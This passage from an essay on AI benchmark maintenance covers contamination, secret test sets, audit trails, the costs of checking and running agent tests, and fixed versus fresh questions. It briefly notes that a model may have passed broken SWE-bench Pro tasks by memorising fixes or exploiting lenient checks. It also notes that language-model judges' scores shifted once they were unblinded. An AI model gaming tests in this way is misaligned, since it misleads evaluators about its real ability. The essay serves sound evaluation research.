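The fingerprint shows that the questions are unchanged but not that they are correct. The four best models gave nine answers that the program marked wrong. In four of these, the models had followed a professional report on points that the questions misstated or left open. Nusrat discovered this after the runs, kept the original grading and reported the effect. A new key wouldn't help with saturation either, because these four models already score between 99.3% and 100% on the calculations.

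*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for scores, using blinded judges and commitments on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). In its pilot, some scores from language-model judges changed once the judges were no longer blinded, so the records should also include what information each judge had.

### Secret questions and trust

Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testers should keep a test's questions, answer keys and scoring rules secret, but publish what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American college admission test, works roughly this way. Its questions are confidential, but the College Board publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

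The main argument for secrecy is that developers can't train on or tune against questions they have never seen. Truong and colleagues also review economic models of incentives. In most of these models, hiding part of a test reduces gaming, though the result depends on the assumptions.

But outsiders have to trust the owner of a secret test. NIST tests face recognition software on secret data, and Truong and colleagues say it is credible partly because it has no commercial stake in the results. Scale AI runs leaderboards that test language models on secret data, but it also supplies developers with training data, so its clients' data may resemble its tests even if nobody intended that.

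Keeping questions secret also works less well for AI models than for students. A student forgets most of the SAT, whereas a tester who uses a commercial model over the internet has to send the provider every question in full. The first result may be uncontaminated, but if the tester uses the same questions on the provider's next model, they have to rely on the provider's promise not to train on them. The protection lasts longer if the developer hands over the model to run in a closed environment, or if the tester replaces the questions.

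A tester can release a small random sample of secret questions so that outsiders have to take less on trust. If outsiders choose 60 of 1,000 questions at random and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the questions are faulty. Only 6% of the set stops being secret, and a fingerprint published beforehand would show that the sample came from the real test.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

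In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (November 2026), Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Publishers would report every score with the results of a manual review of the test, the unstated requirements that its automatic checks impose, the precautions against leaks and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the test is cleaner than the rest, they would report a second score on that part. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal tests. OpenAI, for example, reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming test without disclosing what was in it.

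The proposal's best support comes from SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit found that about 30% of the tasks in the public part were broken. By then the best score on that part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have memorised fixes, or some of the checks may have been too lenient. OpenAI did not publish which tasks were broken, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores on the sound ones.

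An audit trail of this kind would help readers find a faulty test, but they would still need the transcripts and settings in the first table to check a particular score. Each new version of a live test also needs its own review. With three reviewers per question, LiveBench's 200 new questions a month would need 600 reviews.

### Writing and checking

Kiela and colleagues reported in 2021 that writing and checking a simple question cost $0.50 to $0.64 for an ordinary inference test and about $1 for Adversarial NLI. Adversarial NLI cost more partly because many attempts failed. In its third round, 8.6% of the statements were confirmed model errors, so writers produced about 12 statements for each usable one. Writers need more attempts as models improve.

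Those were short statements by crowd workers. Expert questions take far more checking. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 programming tasks to select 500. That is 5,097 reviews, or about ten per selected task. At an assumed $50 per review, the checking would cost about $255,000, or $510 per selected task. Many faulty tasks still got through. Scale Labs cut a set of 2,500 coding prompts to 1,500 after several rounds of review, which raises the cost of each remaining prompt by two thirds.

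Grading can cost more than running the model. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate machine learning papers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one attempt with OpenAI's o1 at $400 per paper. Grading costs another $66 with the smaller o3-mini as judge, but would cost about $830 with o1.

### LiveBench's budget and the cost of agents

White and colleagues planned to maintain LiveBench by testing at most 50 models on 200 new questions a month, or up to 10,000 answers. They thought their institutions could easily afford the computing costs. To limit the number of models, they list only about two versions from each model family. Programs generate many of the questions, and volunteers contribute others.

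If five of the 50 models are new each month, 9,000 of the 10,000 answers come from rerunning old models to keep the comparison fair. The tester could save money by rerunning only ten old models and linking the other 35. This would take 3,000 answers in total, but the scores of those 35 models would be less certain.

The same plan is far more expensive with agents. The table estimates the cost of 10,000 attempts, based on the costs of some 2024 and 2025 models. The first row is an assumption.

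| Kind of task | Cost per attempt | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Short question | $0.01 | $100 |
| Average agent task in HAL's original nine-benchmark study | $1.84 | $18,400 |
| Software repair with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $9.28 | $92,800 |
| PaperBench with o1, including the cheaper judge | $466 | $4.66 million |

Running 50 models once on a software task costs $464 at $9.28 per attempt, close to the assumed $510 for checking the task. With five attempts per model, the runs cost $2,320. Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses five attempts on each of 89 tasks, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) counted 101 agents on its leaderboard. Rerunning every agent on a full set of replacement tasks would take about 45,000 attempts.

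Prices also change between versions. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for science agents, calculates costs from each agent's logged usage and a fixed price list so that a price cut doesn't make a later agent look more efficient.

### Why the usual savings don't help with new questions

Testers can often cut an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark to a hundredth of its size and keep nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a reduction of 2 to 3.5 times at best, from keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. New tasks have no earlier attempts, so testers have to pay for some before they can use this method.

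Another approach is to stop an attempt once its outcome is predictable. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports large savings with little effect on scores or rankings, but it used existing benchmarks and predicted each agent's outcomes from other agents' results.

Sharing transcripts would let researchers reuse each other's runs, which is one purpose of *Every Eval Ever*. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined. That seems too optimistic, since using a result twice halves the cost per use, while its own best figure for shortening agent tests is a 3.5-fold reduction. Reuse also works only while the questions stay the same.

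### Who can afford renewal, and what happens when it stops

One researcher can maintain a test with generated questions and short answers. Nusrat, the only author of *MedPhysBench*, collected about 13,200 answers from 12 models, more than LiveBench's monthly maximum. Long agent tests are mostly limited to well-funded organisations. For example, running six models three times each on PaperBench would cost over $150,000. Princeton University relies on funding from foundations and on free model access from OpenAI and Google, whose models it tests.

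Even funded projects can stop being updated. Princeton University has paused adding new models to HAL while its researchers study reliability. A notice of the pause was up by April 2026 and was still there in mid-November. Anyone can still run LiveCodeBench, but its latest release has no problems from after April 2025, so it is now a fixed test for newer models.

Other leaderboards stay current by dropping old models. Google (2026) added GPT-5.3 Codex to its Android Bench leaderboard in April and archived it in June. Dropping models reduces the number of reruns but shortens the time in which readers can compare models directly.

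### When a fixed set is the better purchase

A tester with 50 models to test and a budget for 200 expert questions a year could write all 200 in January or 50 each quarter. Either plan takes 10,000 answers, and a model that takes part all year answers 200 questions. But under the quarterly plan, a buyer comparing two models in April would have results on only 50 questions.

If both models solve about 70% and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is

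√(0.21 / 200) ≈ 3.2 points

with the fixed set and 6.5 points with 50 questions. The fixed set may also have leaked, which adds a bias if one model gains more than the other. The two plans have the same mean squared error when

3.2² + bias² = 6.5²,

so the bias would have to exceed about 5.6 points before the quarterly questions gave the more accurate comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated gains of the three 2025 models in the earlier table differed by less than 3 points after adjusting for difficulty, so the fixed set would win. On GSM8K, some models lost 8 points on new questions and others almost none, so the quarterly set would win.

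A large fixed set of questions is a better use of money than a fresh set when questions are expensive and the models have had similar exposure to them. It also suits researchers who compare training methods and control the training data. When a program can write and score short questions, replacing them costs so little that the tester can have a set that is both large and fresh.

Splitting the budget into 160 fixed and 40 fresh questions makes it possible to detect only large leaks. For a model that solves 70%, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 8 points, so a leak would have to raise the fixed score by roughly 16 points to be detectable.
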